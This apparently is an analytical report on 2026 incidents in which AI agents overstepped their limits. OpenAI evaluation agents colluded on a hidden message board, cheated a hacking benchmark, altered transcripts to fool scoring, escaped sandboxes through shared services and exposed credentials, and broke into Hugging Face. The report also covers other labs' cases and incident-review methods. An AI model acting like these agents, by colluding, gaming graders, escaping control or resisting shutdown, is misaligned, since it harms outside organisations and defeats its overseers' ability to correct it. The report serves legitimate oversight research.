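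The strongest evidence for this cause is which tasks agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Part of the gap may be because agents work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the board.

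Impossible tasks are only part of the explanation. OpenAI reports that most of the agents had already found the correct flag by cheating. They continued because they believed the scoring software would also check how they had found it. It did not, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores. Continuing after finding the answer would have been a problem even if every task had been solvable.

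The agent of 20 September also turned to the network after its proper tools failed. But OpenAI says the reward signal in that run already penalized what it did, so training was not simply rewarding bad behaviour. The model may have picked up the habit earlier, or the penalty may have come too rarely to outweigh it. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model, which suggests it did not trust the penalty to remove the habit. This cause is hard to test for the government websites, because OpenAI describes most of the activity it has reviewed as routine research, and it is unclear whether the agents that overstepped had tasks they could not complete.

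OpenAI now plans to reward agents for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. That addresses this cause directly and would help even in an environment with an undiscovered gap.

### Shared services and exposed credentials

The agents used a shared credential to create their message board in May, and in June they used the same credential as a starting point for gaining administrator rights. After OpenAI withdrew it, they built the second board with a server function that did not require a login. The credential had made setting up a board easier, but the agents did not need it as long as they all had access to the same server.

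The September escape also went through a supporting service. In both cases OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct route to the internet, but the agents got out through a service that the test environment needed and that had its own internet connection. Such services are easy to overlook because people think of them as background infrastructure.

Credentials left in public are a separate problem that no laboratory can fix alone, because laboratories can't make other people revoke them. Agents used exposed logins at Hugging Face in May and July and at the Census Bureau, and an exposed token in the UK institute's tests. A laboratory can still train its agents not to use such credentials and watch for agents that do.

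### Repairs that close one route

The July repairs lasted about a day. The agents that built the second board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the open route to the internet existed. Wiping the server removed the agents' notes, but no work on the server could have removed what the model had learned while leaving notes was useful.

Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), argues that OpenAI clearly knew its agents were exploiting the package server but added no monitoring that would catch them doing it again. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". His factual claims are well supported, because responders found a complete takeover of the server on 5 July, and OpenAI's software for reading models' reasoning was not running on these evaluations. Whether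 this was negligence depends on what the leaders knew. They apparently saw a flawed server, which they fixed, and missed that many agents were working together to get out.

OpenAI's short list of approved destinations, introduced after July, is a broader remedy, but it works only if somebody has thought of every service that can reach the outside, and in September one had been overlooked. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes a further move to offline environments. During the September pause, the company had its own agents attack the defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws and configuration errors that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these before it resumed. METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses that week and had not verified OpenAI's fixes,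 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Each repair closes only particular routes, and no large system ever runs out of flaws, so a laboratory also needs agents that are less inclined to look for flaws and a reliable way to stop them when they do. This cause doesn't explain the cases at Irregular or the UK institute, where the connection was open from the start.

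### Warnings and the power to stop a run

OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the intrusion. The late-May sighting is the best example, because the team that saw the message board apparently never told the people who would later need to know about it.

Poor communication explains the response to the 27 June alert less well. On-call responders within the security process received the alert, investigated it, and understood much of what was happening. Better communication upwards might have led to a different decision, but the immediate fault was poor judgement, probably because OpenAI had no rule defining such behaviour as an incident. It has since started writing one, which covers attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents.

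Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have removed the hacking tasks that later led agents to Hugging Face and given OpenAI time to investigate further. But it might not have been enough. Agents had built the board and first reached the internet during training runs, so OpenAI would have had to stop other work too.

In September the warning reached a person, who acknowledged it, but the automatic stop did not work and nobody was sure whether to stop the run by hand. OpenAI knew about the behaviour and let it continue for two and a half hours, much as it had in June, although this time by accident. This failure to stop the run is the easiest of the four causes to fix, because a rule that any responder may stop a run, and must do so when in doubt, requires no advance in AI research. Stopping for a false alert does lose training time, and a company in a race will be tempted to avoid that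 loss.

### The human intrusions

The cause that best explains the human cases is access broader than the work requires. It fits the contractor's account that opened Mythos Preview, the OpenAI forum that the hacker read in 2023, and the shared code repository that the Hacktron AI researchers reached in July 2026.

Those two OpenAI cases are also some evidence that repairs were narrow. The company said it had fixed the problem behind the 2023 intrusion, but three years later a few compromised accounts still gave access to a great deal. The intruders may have got in by quite different routes, so the link between the cases is loose.

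The response to warnings also played a part. Two employees warned OpenAI executives about weak monitoring of tests. The executives had the power to act but gave the release date more weight, so a better reporting line would not have helped in that case.

Rewarded persistence does not really apply to the human intruders, who had their own motives. None of the four causes explains much about Linwei Ding, who copied his employer's documents, or about customers who opened accounts under false names.

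### More incidents or more searching

The number of known cases grew quickly after July. This may be because agents were getting out more often, or because people had started looking for cases. Independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found signs that OpenAI's agents had used two Hugging Face accounts to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026). Researchers who reviewed the activity thought the agents were testing the network for openings, and found no evidence of a breach. The activity became public in September, but it happened before the July intrusion.

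Many other incidents were also discovered late. The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reports that six investigations found more than ten further websites that OpenAI's agents had used for unauthorized messages earlier in the year. The intrusion into an Australian government site took place on 18 June and became public in September. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg, in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*, report that OpenAI expects its review to take months, so the number of known incidents would keep rising even if no new ones occurred.

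More searching probably explains much of the increase, but not all of it, because the escape of 20 September was new. OpenAI also made one measurement in which the amount of searching stayed the same, by applying its detection software to a whole training run of the main research model. Unauthorized communication between agents stayed about as common throughout the run, but the serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply towards the end. This is good evidence that training can make the behaviour worse. However, it comes from a single run of a model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, so it doesn't show whether models across the industry are escaping more often.

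To decide between the two readings, a laboratory would have to publish figures of this kind for each month:

- incidents by the date on which they happened, with their severity
- the number of runs in which an agent had tools and some possible route out
- how difficult the tasks were and how long the agents could work on them
- results from one detection method applied to the whole period, with the share of known cases that it catches

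If the rate per run stayed level when incidents were sorted by the date they happened, the growing count would come from more searching and more runs. For example, if agents crossed a boundary in 20 of 100,000 runs in May and 40 of 400,000 in September, the count would have doubled while the rate halved. Outside organizations would still face twice as many intrusions, so the lower rate would be only partly reassuring.

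Comparing separate searches would help estimate how many cases they all missed. Suppose OpenAI listed 40 affected websites for one month, outsiders listed 20, and 10 appeared on both lists. OpenAI's search would have caught half of the websites the outsiders found. If it caught the same share of all affected websites, the total would be about 80. The real total would probably be higher, because both searches are more likely to find conspicuous cases.

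Casar has asked OpenAI how often its models accessed the internet from training and test environments without authorization. He writes that the company acknowledged earlier activity in May and June but declined to count it. Even with a full answer, one would need to know the number of runs to tell whether the problem was growing.

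## What an independent incident review examines

Even a complete count of incidents, each with its date, would not explain why any of them happened. An incident review tries to explain that and to judge whether the remedies fit. When the intruder is an AI agent, the review can involve three quite different investigations:

- A forensic inquiry works out which systems the agent entered and what it took, mainly from server logs and access records.
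- A behavioural inquiry works out what the model did and on what reasoning, from transcripts and from experiments with the model.
- An organizational inquiry works out which decisions let it happen, from alerts, messages between staff, and interviews.

A company that conducts only a forensic inquiry may fix the wrong problem. When OpenAI rebuilt its hijacked package server in early July, its leaders did not know that agents had been using the server to work together, and the agents soon had a new message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first saw even the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security issue. OpenAI later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

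OpenAI examined the forensic and organizational questions itself, in a technical report with chapters on the systems the agents entered, the company's response, and the lessons for security and training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and gives none of the employees'. The missing employee reasoning matters more, because the outside investigation published the same week quotes the models at length. Outsiders still have only fragmentary evidence of how OpenAI's staff made their decisions, such as the emails that the New York Times saw.

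### The questions METR proposed

On 28 July METR published a proposal for investigating serious misbehaviour by agents. As The Decoder summarizes it, the central aim is to find out what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment gave rise to them. The questions fall into four groups:

- **The facts.** Which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards on? How did their reasoning develop? Did they try to deceive people, and did separate copies of a model work together?
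- **Willingness to do worse.** Would the agent have done something more severe in other circumstances?
- **Origin in training.** Did particular reinforcement learning runs strengthen the behaviour, and did it appear suddenly?
- **Remedies.** Would the developer's planned countermeasures reliably reach the cause?

Investigators can answer most of the factual questions from transcripts. It is harder to judge whether an agent was willing to do more harm, because one that destroyed nothing may have held back or may have had no reason to destroy anything. Investigators have to rerun the model in altered situations to find out which, so METR wants them to be able to run every model involved.

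Reviewers need access to the training data to answer questions about training. METR suggests searching the data automatically to see how often similar incidents occurred during training. In a more demanding test, called ablation, researchers remove part of the data, train the model again, and see whether its behaviour changes. This could be very expensive for a frontier model. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

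### The scope of the August review

Wijk and colleagues carried out a narrower investigation of this kind. They agreed its scope with OpenAI on 29 July, the day after METR's proposal appeared, and published their results on 26 August. The review had seven questions:

1. Which models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and did OpenAI use them internally, only for testing, or without any intention of releasing them?
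2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did different copies of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym, the hacking test that they were taking, contribute to their behaviour?

The first six topics closely follow METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Three of METR's proposed topics were left for later: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have taken more harmful actions, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

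The review examined the agents' behaviour over a short period. OpenAI set the dates as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week. The review therefore excluded the agents' first message boards in May and most of their attack on OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues also did not examine whether agents had used the July message board to attack targets other than Hugging Face.

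### Transcripts, messages and interviews

The reviewers expected to spend two days at OpenAI but returned twice, for a total of six days. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that shaped the group's plans without taking part in the break-in. For the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board (1,074 from its internal research model and 122 from GPT‑5.6 Sol). Some of these were also in the first set, so the reviewers had about 1,300 different transcripts in total.

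OpenAI also supplied 1.2 million entries from the board. Most were fragments, because agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. Once reassembled, the entries come to roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Counting each entry as a separate message would overstate the traffic about seventeenfold. As a third source, the reviewers spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, who described their impressions of the incident and how the company had assembled the data.

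A message on the board might include a name its author had chosen, but it did not identify the run that produced it. The reviewers matched messages to runs by searching the transcripts for the action that had written a message. To test how complete their collection was, they drew 100 messages at random from the week of 7 to 13 July and tried to trace each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

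The transcripts contain slightly less of that activity, just over 90 percent. Most have small gaps, partly because resets of the agents' virtual computers erased recent steps. The reviewers might therefore have an agent's transcript but not the step in which it wrote a particular message.

A sample of 100 can show that the collection is not missing half the conversation, but not precisely how much of the conversation it contains. If the reviewers had traced 97 of the 100, for example, the true share could plausibly be from about 91 to 99 percent. The test also covers only the main board, which OpenAI estimates carried at least 95 percent of the agents' unauthorized communication through the package server. Wijk and colleagues found the estimate consistent with what they saw but did not check it carefully. They also found agents exchanging files on outside services, though probably not many.

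The transcripts recorded only roughly when each run started and ended, so the reviewers had to estimate the time of each action to establish the order of events. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 of the actions. Their hour-by-hour account of the attack depends on these estimates.

### What the agents did together

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The attackers were a small minority of all the agents, but more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated on 11 July soon joined it.

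The board may have turned ordinary agents into attackers, but most of the agents that found it had been looking for a way to cheat, usually because their task was impossible, so they were probably more inclined to join than the average agent. The review could not separate these effects.

About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of the research model, and about 5 percent were GPT‑5.6 Sol. We can't tell from these shares which model was more likely to take part without knowing how many agents OpenAI launched on each.

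The original prompts did not permit the attack. They instructed each agent to use one specified weakness in its target and warned that it would fail if it got in another way. But once agents reached the board, they received requests and assignments from other agents, which they may have treated as instructions. The review's scope did not include whether their training to collaborate explains this obedience.

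One agent, which had a much larger budget than the agent that started the board, gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originated with it. Agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help others. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to agree, so a desire to pass the test cannot be the whole explanation.

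### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers to their tasks. A published paper about ExploitGym had led them to believe, mistakenly, that the scoring software would also check their method. They searched Hugging Face for records of other runs of the test, hoping to learn how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues believe this was a stronger motive than stealing legitimate solutions, partly because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had none.

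The behavior of the agent that gave out so many assignments also supports the reviewers' explanation. The agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the practice machines used in the test, and it sent other agents to find out. When they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. This is better evidence than the agents' statements alone because it shows what an agent did when the expected benefit disappeared.

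According to the review, the agents realized the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought the research on the board would be widely useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

ExploitGym contributed to the incident. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of its tasks cannot be solved with the intended weakness. The tasks involve flaws in existing software, so agents had an obvious reason to look for other versions of that software on the package server, where they noticed each other. The agents also ran in very large numbers, some for days.

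The estimated share of impossible tasks is higher than the 22 percent of tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved before the intrusion. If both figures are right, models had already received credit for some impossible tasks through unintended solutions, so earlier ExploitGym scores included some cheating.

However, an impossible task did not make an attack inevitable. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the test, at least 6,000 would have had an impossible task, five times the number that used the board. Some of the others may have given up, and some may have run out of time before they found the board.

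### Limits of the records and the analysis

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. One person would need about 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens, and about 65 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. The reviewers therefore had GPT‑5.6 Sol do much of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which they checked by hand where they could.

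Checking was difficult because short passages made little sense out of context. Wijk and colleagues thought one term referred to a phase of a joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They expect that other errors remain, and they think a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so its summaries may make the agents' reasoning look more innocent than it was, or their teamwork more impressive. Copies of Sol had joined the attack, which meant the model was examining the conduct of its own copies and their collaborators. The reviewers did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

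Researchers can count messages with simple text searches, so the figures for the board's traffic are fairly reliable. The account of the agents' motives is less reliable because it depends on which passages Sol selected and how it summarized them. A second analysis by a competitor's model would be a useful check, if OpenAI were willing to share the transcripts with it.

Agents had also altered small parts of at least 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently to test ways of fooling the scoring software. The reviewers could not rule out having missed other changes.

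### Why a harmful act does not establish intent

Even perfect records of what an agent did might leave its reasons unclear. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls investigating those reasons model forensics. The post counts a harmful act as misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system didn't realize it was causing harm.

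The remedy depends on why the model deleted the code that monitors it. If it was trying to make a program faster, a filter that requires approval before destructive actions should be enough. A model that deletes the code to escape supervision will look for a way around the filter, so the developer needs stronger and more expensive protections.

The post lists ten cases in which closer study found a more benign explanation for alarming behaviour. In one, models working on mathematics problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow shutdown. The models were apparently confused about whether to finish the problems or permit the shutdown, although their behaviour looked like self-preservation. It disappeared when researchers stated that the shutdown instruction came first. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after testers planted defamatory material about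 Anthropic. It had apparently taken the material for an attack of the kind it was trained to ignore.

Anthropic attributed overly aggressive actions by Mythos Preview to a drive to complete the user's goals that was so strong it outweighed the risks. This explanation rules out hostility towards the user, but the behaviour it describes closely resembles the recklessness that Anthropic later identified in its models' break-ins.

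Investigators can test an explanation by working out what it predicts and then changing one thing at a time. In one such study, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot AI model, to make a small change to a software library, but a check blocked the change until many existing errors were fixed. In 13 percent of runs, the model got around the check, against its instructions. If it was avoiding work, it should have gotten around the check less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had misunderstood the instructions, it should sometimes have advised another person to leave the errors alone, but it never did.

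The researchers then looked for signs that the model was hiding what it had done by letting it choose how thoroughly someone would review its work. It was no more likely to choose the review that would miss the workaround when it had cheated than when it had not. They concluded that the model was lazy and found no substantial evidence that it was misaligned, though they caution that it may have recognized or misunderstood the test.

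The attack on Hugging Face looks like misalignment by the post's definition, since the agents reportedly knew that it was out of bounds. An agent's admission of wrongdoing is also more persuasive than a claim of innocence, because it gives the agent no excuse for continuing. But in model forensics, written reasoning is a source of hypotheses that still need testing. In September, Anthropic had to revise a conclusion it had reached by accepting its models' stated belief that they were in a simulation.

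The August reviewers could not run such tests on the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use. With access to it, they could have restarted an agent shortly before it joined the attack and told it, truthfully, that the scoring software checked only the answer. If the agent then submitted its answer and stopped, that would strongly support the reviewers' account of its motive. If it still joined the attack, it did so for some other reason.

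Anthropic was able to restart its models and question them. It found that Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This is another reason not to rely on a model's own explanation. The company published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could check its analysis.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a similar test on Mythos 5 after the model had tried to insert malicious code into a public project. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, the institute's staff told the model explicitly that a real person was involved, and the rate of attacks did not fall. In Anthropic's tests, however, the model stopped when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. The model may have doubted the staff's statement because nothing in its surroundings confirmed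 it, or the tests may have differed in some other way. In either case, Mythos 5's behavior is not fully explained by a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation.

The Hugging Face attack would be much harder to reconstruct than Anthropic's runs. Each of those runs involved one agent working alone, so researchers could restore its history and let it continue. In the July attack, hundreds of agents influenced each other while using live services that have since changed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends that developers save at least the transcript and the state of the files, and suggests that a language model could imitate the missing services. Imitating them might work for one agent, but errors would multiply in a simulation of 1,200 agents.

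### Which questions remain unanswered

The August review answered most of METR's factual questions for one week in July. Its other questions remain largely open.

Nobody outside OpenAI has established whether the agents would have done worse. They caused little reported destruction at Hugging Face, but restraint may not be the reason. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably shut them down, and do not know whether the agents would otherwise have reached their goals. OpenAI encrypted the main model's weights, so experiments could still be possible if the company restored access to the model.

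How the behaviour arose in training is also unsettled. OpenAI attributes it largely to training that rewarded cheating and persistence, but no independent researcher has tested this explanation on the model's training data. Anthropic examined its production models and training data back to the Claude 4 series but found no single cause of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5. The biased reasoning appeared during training but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly encourage it. Adding more training on good conduct reduced it.

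It is uncertain whether that remedy addresses the cause. Newer Claude models behave better in tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to the models' awareness that they are being tested. If it is mostly awareness, the newer models may behave no better than Mythos 5 when they recognize that a situation is real. The August review did not assess OpenAI's planned remedies.

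METR may answer some of these questions for Anthropic. By 9 September, METR had agreed to investigate the four incidents there, with access to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. On 5 November METR published a report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was a separate project. METR does not appear to have published any findings from the incident investigation.

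## How independent the reviews have been

The August review at OpenAI left some questions open because the evidence was difficult and others because OpenAI had not agreed to them. A reviewer can be honest and careful and still give a misleading picture if the company under review chose which week to examine. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and six questions help to judge it:

- Who chooses the reviewers? A company can pick people who are unlikely to embarrass it.
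- Who sets the scope? Reviewers rarely find a failure in a place they have agreed not to look.
- Who controls the evidence and the interviews? Reviewers can't ask for a record they don't know exists, and staff may speak differently if their employer arranged the conversation.
- Who pays? People tend to go easier on whoever funds their work.
- Who may redact the report? The reviewers may learn something that readers never do.
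- Can anyone compel answers? Without that power, a company can refuse a request or the whole review.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

OpenAI invited the three reviewers, and no law required it to. Two were METR employees. The third, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR, according to METR's copy of Wijk and colleagues' report.

OpenAI also chose the dates. It started the review period on 26 June, when agents first gained administrator access to the package server, and ended it on 13 July, the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These are sensible limits for a study of that attack, but they left out most of the agents' attack on OpenAI itself. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks the omitted attack is probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the causes. The Indian Express'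 *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a republished New York Times article, quotes him as saying that the review covered "arguably not even the most important parts". His criticism carries extra weight because Redwood took part in the review.

The reviewers could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. They could not search OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied it several times. The company first allowed them two days, then invited them back twice. Ajeya Cotra of METR told the Times that the reviewers' view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they understood how the agents had organized themselves only on the last day. A report written after two days would have been much worse. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the extra time, but it could have refused.

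The reviewers could not run the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. But OpenAI itself had decided to withdraw the model, and nobody else could require it to keep a working copy for investigators.

METR does not accept payment for such reviews, but it does accept free use of a company's models. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $67,000 a day. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Free credits create less of a conflict than a fee, because the reviewers can't keep them. But a nonprofit would struggle to pay for this much computing itself, and the credits were for OpenAI's models, so the reviewers had a strong practical reason to analyse the evidence with models made by the company they were examining.

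OpenAI let the reviewers describe the scope and terms of their work but could remove any other non-public information. The reviewers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the reviewers paraphrased others. It also removed some figures, part of an agent's name, and some information about how it had trained and used the main model. The reviewers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cases they mark. The missing information about training is probably the most serious loss, because outsiders need it to judge whether other developers' models might behave the same way.

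OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the reviewers changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response. Authors often ask the subject of a report to check it for errors, but changes of emphasis are more delicate because they can make readers more or less alarmed by the same facts.

The main objection to calling such a review independent is that the reviewers depend on the company for their next invitation. This puts pressure on them even if OpenAI never asks for gentler wording. Wijk and colleagues partly concede the objection in a footnote. METR's work relies on good relationships with developers, and the reviewers knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They acknowledge that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but stand by their substantive conclusions. Readers can't tell which passages would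 otherwise have been different.

The reviewers reply that OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, answered their questions openly and set a strong precedent. OpenAI's spokesperson also called the collaboration an important precedent for the industry. The report supports much of this reply, because it contains a lot that embarrasses OpenAI and that outsiders could not have learned from the company's own account. But if other developers copy the terms of this review, it will become normal for a company to choose the period under review and edit the result.

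### Deeper access and less publication

The same organizations have worked at OpenAI on different terms. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT‑5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public post. This approval requirement gives a company more control than a right to remove particular secrets, because the company can withhold approval for any reason.

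From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its monitoring of agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes this work, which overlapped with the Hugging Face review but was separate from it. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak with some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site and the researchers used OpenAI-issued computers that never left the building.

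The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. They had deeper access to OpenAI's systems than the August reviewers, but the public learned much less from their evaluation.

Reuters reported that companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, which gives them a reason for this trade. But secrecy doesn't require letting the company decide everything. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot involving Google DeepMind in which Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts. This protects the evaluator, because the company could otherwise learn what the tests look for. A similar arrangement for incident reports might let an outside referee, rather than the developer, decide whether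 a passage contains a secret.

### CrowdStrike and legal privilege

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI said it had also worked with CrowdStrike, a forensic firm, on the technical investigation. Such a firm probably has better tools and more experience for tracing an intrusion than three AI researchers. But its client decides what it investigates and usually what happens to the results. Readers would need CrowdStrike's own report to know which of OpenAI's findings it validated and whether it disagreed with any.

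Such reports often stay secret because of legal privilege. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and work-product protection covers material prepared in anticipation of a lawsuit. If a company's lawyers hire a forensic firm to help them give advice, they can argue that both rules cover the firm's report and refuse to hand it to people who sue the company.

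Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a court can still order the company to produce its server logs. But the opposing side gets millions of lines of records without the expert's explanation. Its own expert has to repeat the work, often years later and without access to the original machines.

Courts sometimes reject this claim. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over the security firm Mandiant's report on a data breach at the bank. The bank's lawyers had directed the work, but Mandiant already had a contract for the same kind of service, and the court concluded that the bank would have commissioned a similar report without any lawsuit.

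Companies can respond by keeping the legal investigation separate, or by putting less in writing. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz, the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff and the computer scientist Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with security breaches. They found that lawyers often discourage forensic firms from writing full reports or recommending improvements, and limit which employees see the findings. Secrecy that protects a company in court can therefore keep its engineers from learning how to prevent another breach.

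One argument for legal privilege is that a company may investigate less frankly, or not at all, if it expects its opponents to read every early guess. OpenAI had reason to expect lawsuits by August, when 15 states were demanding information, and California sued in November. It is unclear whether OpenAI's lawyers hired CrowdStrike. If they did, CrowdStrike's detailed findings may stay private, however good the investigation was, unless OpenAI waives privilege or a court rejects the claim.

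### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

On 31 August Anthropic announced that it planned to work with METR on an independent review. If METR's initial eight weeks began on 9 September, when the agreement was in place, they would have ended around 4 November. The lack of published findings may mean that METR needed more time or that the draft is under review, but it is not evidence for or against a favourable result.

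The known terms are better than OpenAI's in two respects. METR has weeks instead of days, and it can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It can therefore investigate whether the break-ins belong to a broader pattern, a question the August agreement at OpenAI excluded.

Anthropic found its fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR, before the inquiry began. A company may search more carefully when it knows that someone else will read the same records.

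METR's policy of taking no fee presumably applies to its work with Anthropic too. The arrangement is still voluntary, and its independence will depend largely on what Anthropic lets METR publish and whether METR can explain any gaps.

### The embedded assessors at OpenAI

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have access like that of employees. On 16 November the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first four organizations. The company said the work also supported its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies had signed in September.

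The four assessors have different tasks and terms, according to the announcements that Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

- Apollo Research will test whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. Its team gets selected models, training checkpoints, training data and records of flagged behaviour, and will publish two reports.
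- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI concedes that this is less than METR proposed, and a second, broader assessment of monitoring depends on further agreement.
- Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access.
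- Goodfire will study models' internal workings to monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, which seems right. Helping a company improve its models is valuable, but it makes the helper partly responsible for the result. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The report suggests that Goodfire wants to stay separate, but also that the two companies have discussed a much closer relationship.

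Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the organizations seem able to talk to employees. She told NPR that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Those messages can show who knew about a problem and what they decided. For example, assessors can't learn from an agent's transcript why OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym evaluation continue on 27 June.

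Apollo's interviews with OpenAI employees are also restricted. Apollo may speak freely with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which makes it hard for a worried employee to speak in confidence. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

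Recent dismissals may make staff even more cautious. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face incident, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in a collaboration with outsiders. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but even justified dismissals give employees who are unsure what the rules allow a reason to say less. All three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the negotiations were necessary after such a promise.

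Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team, and that OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the magazine based its criticism on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak with people who are not on the approved list, and they can use an established process to have OpenAI confirm what they learn informally. OpenAI has also written rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

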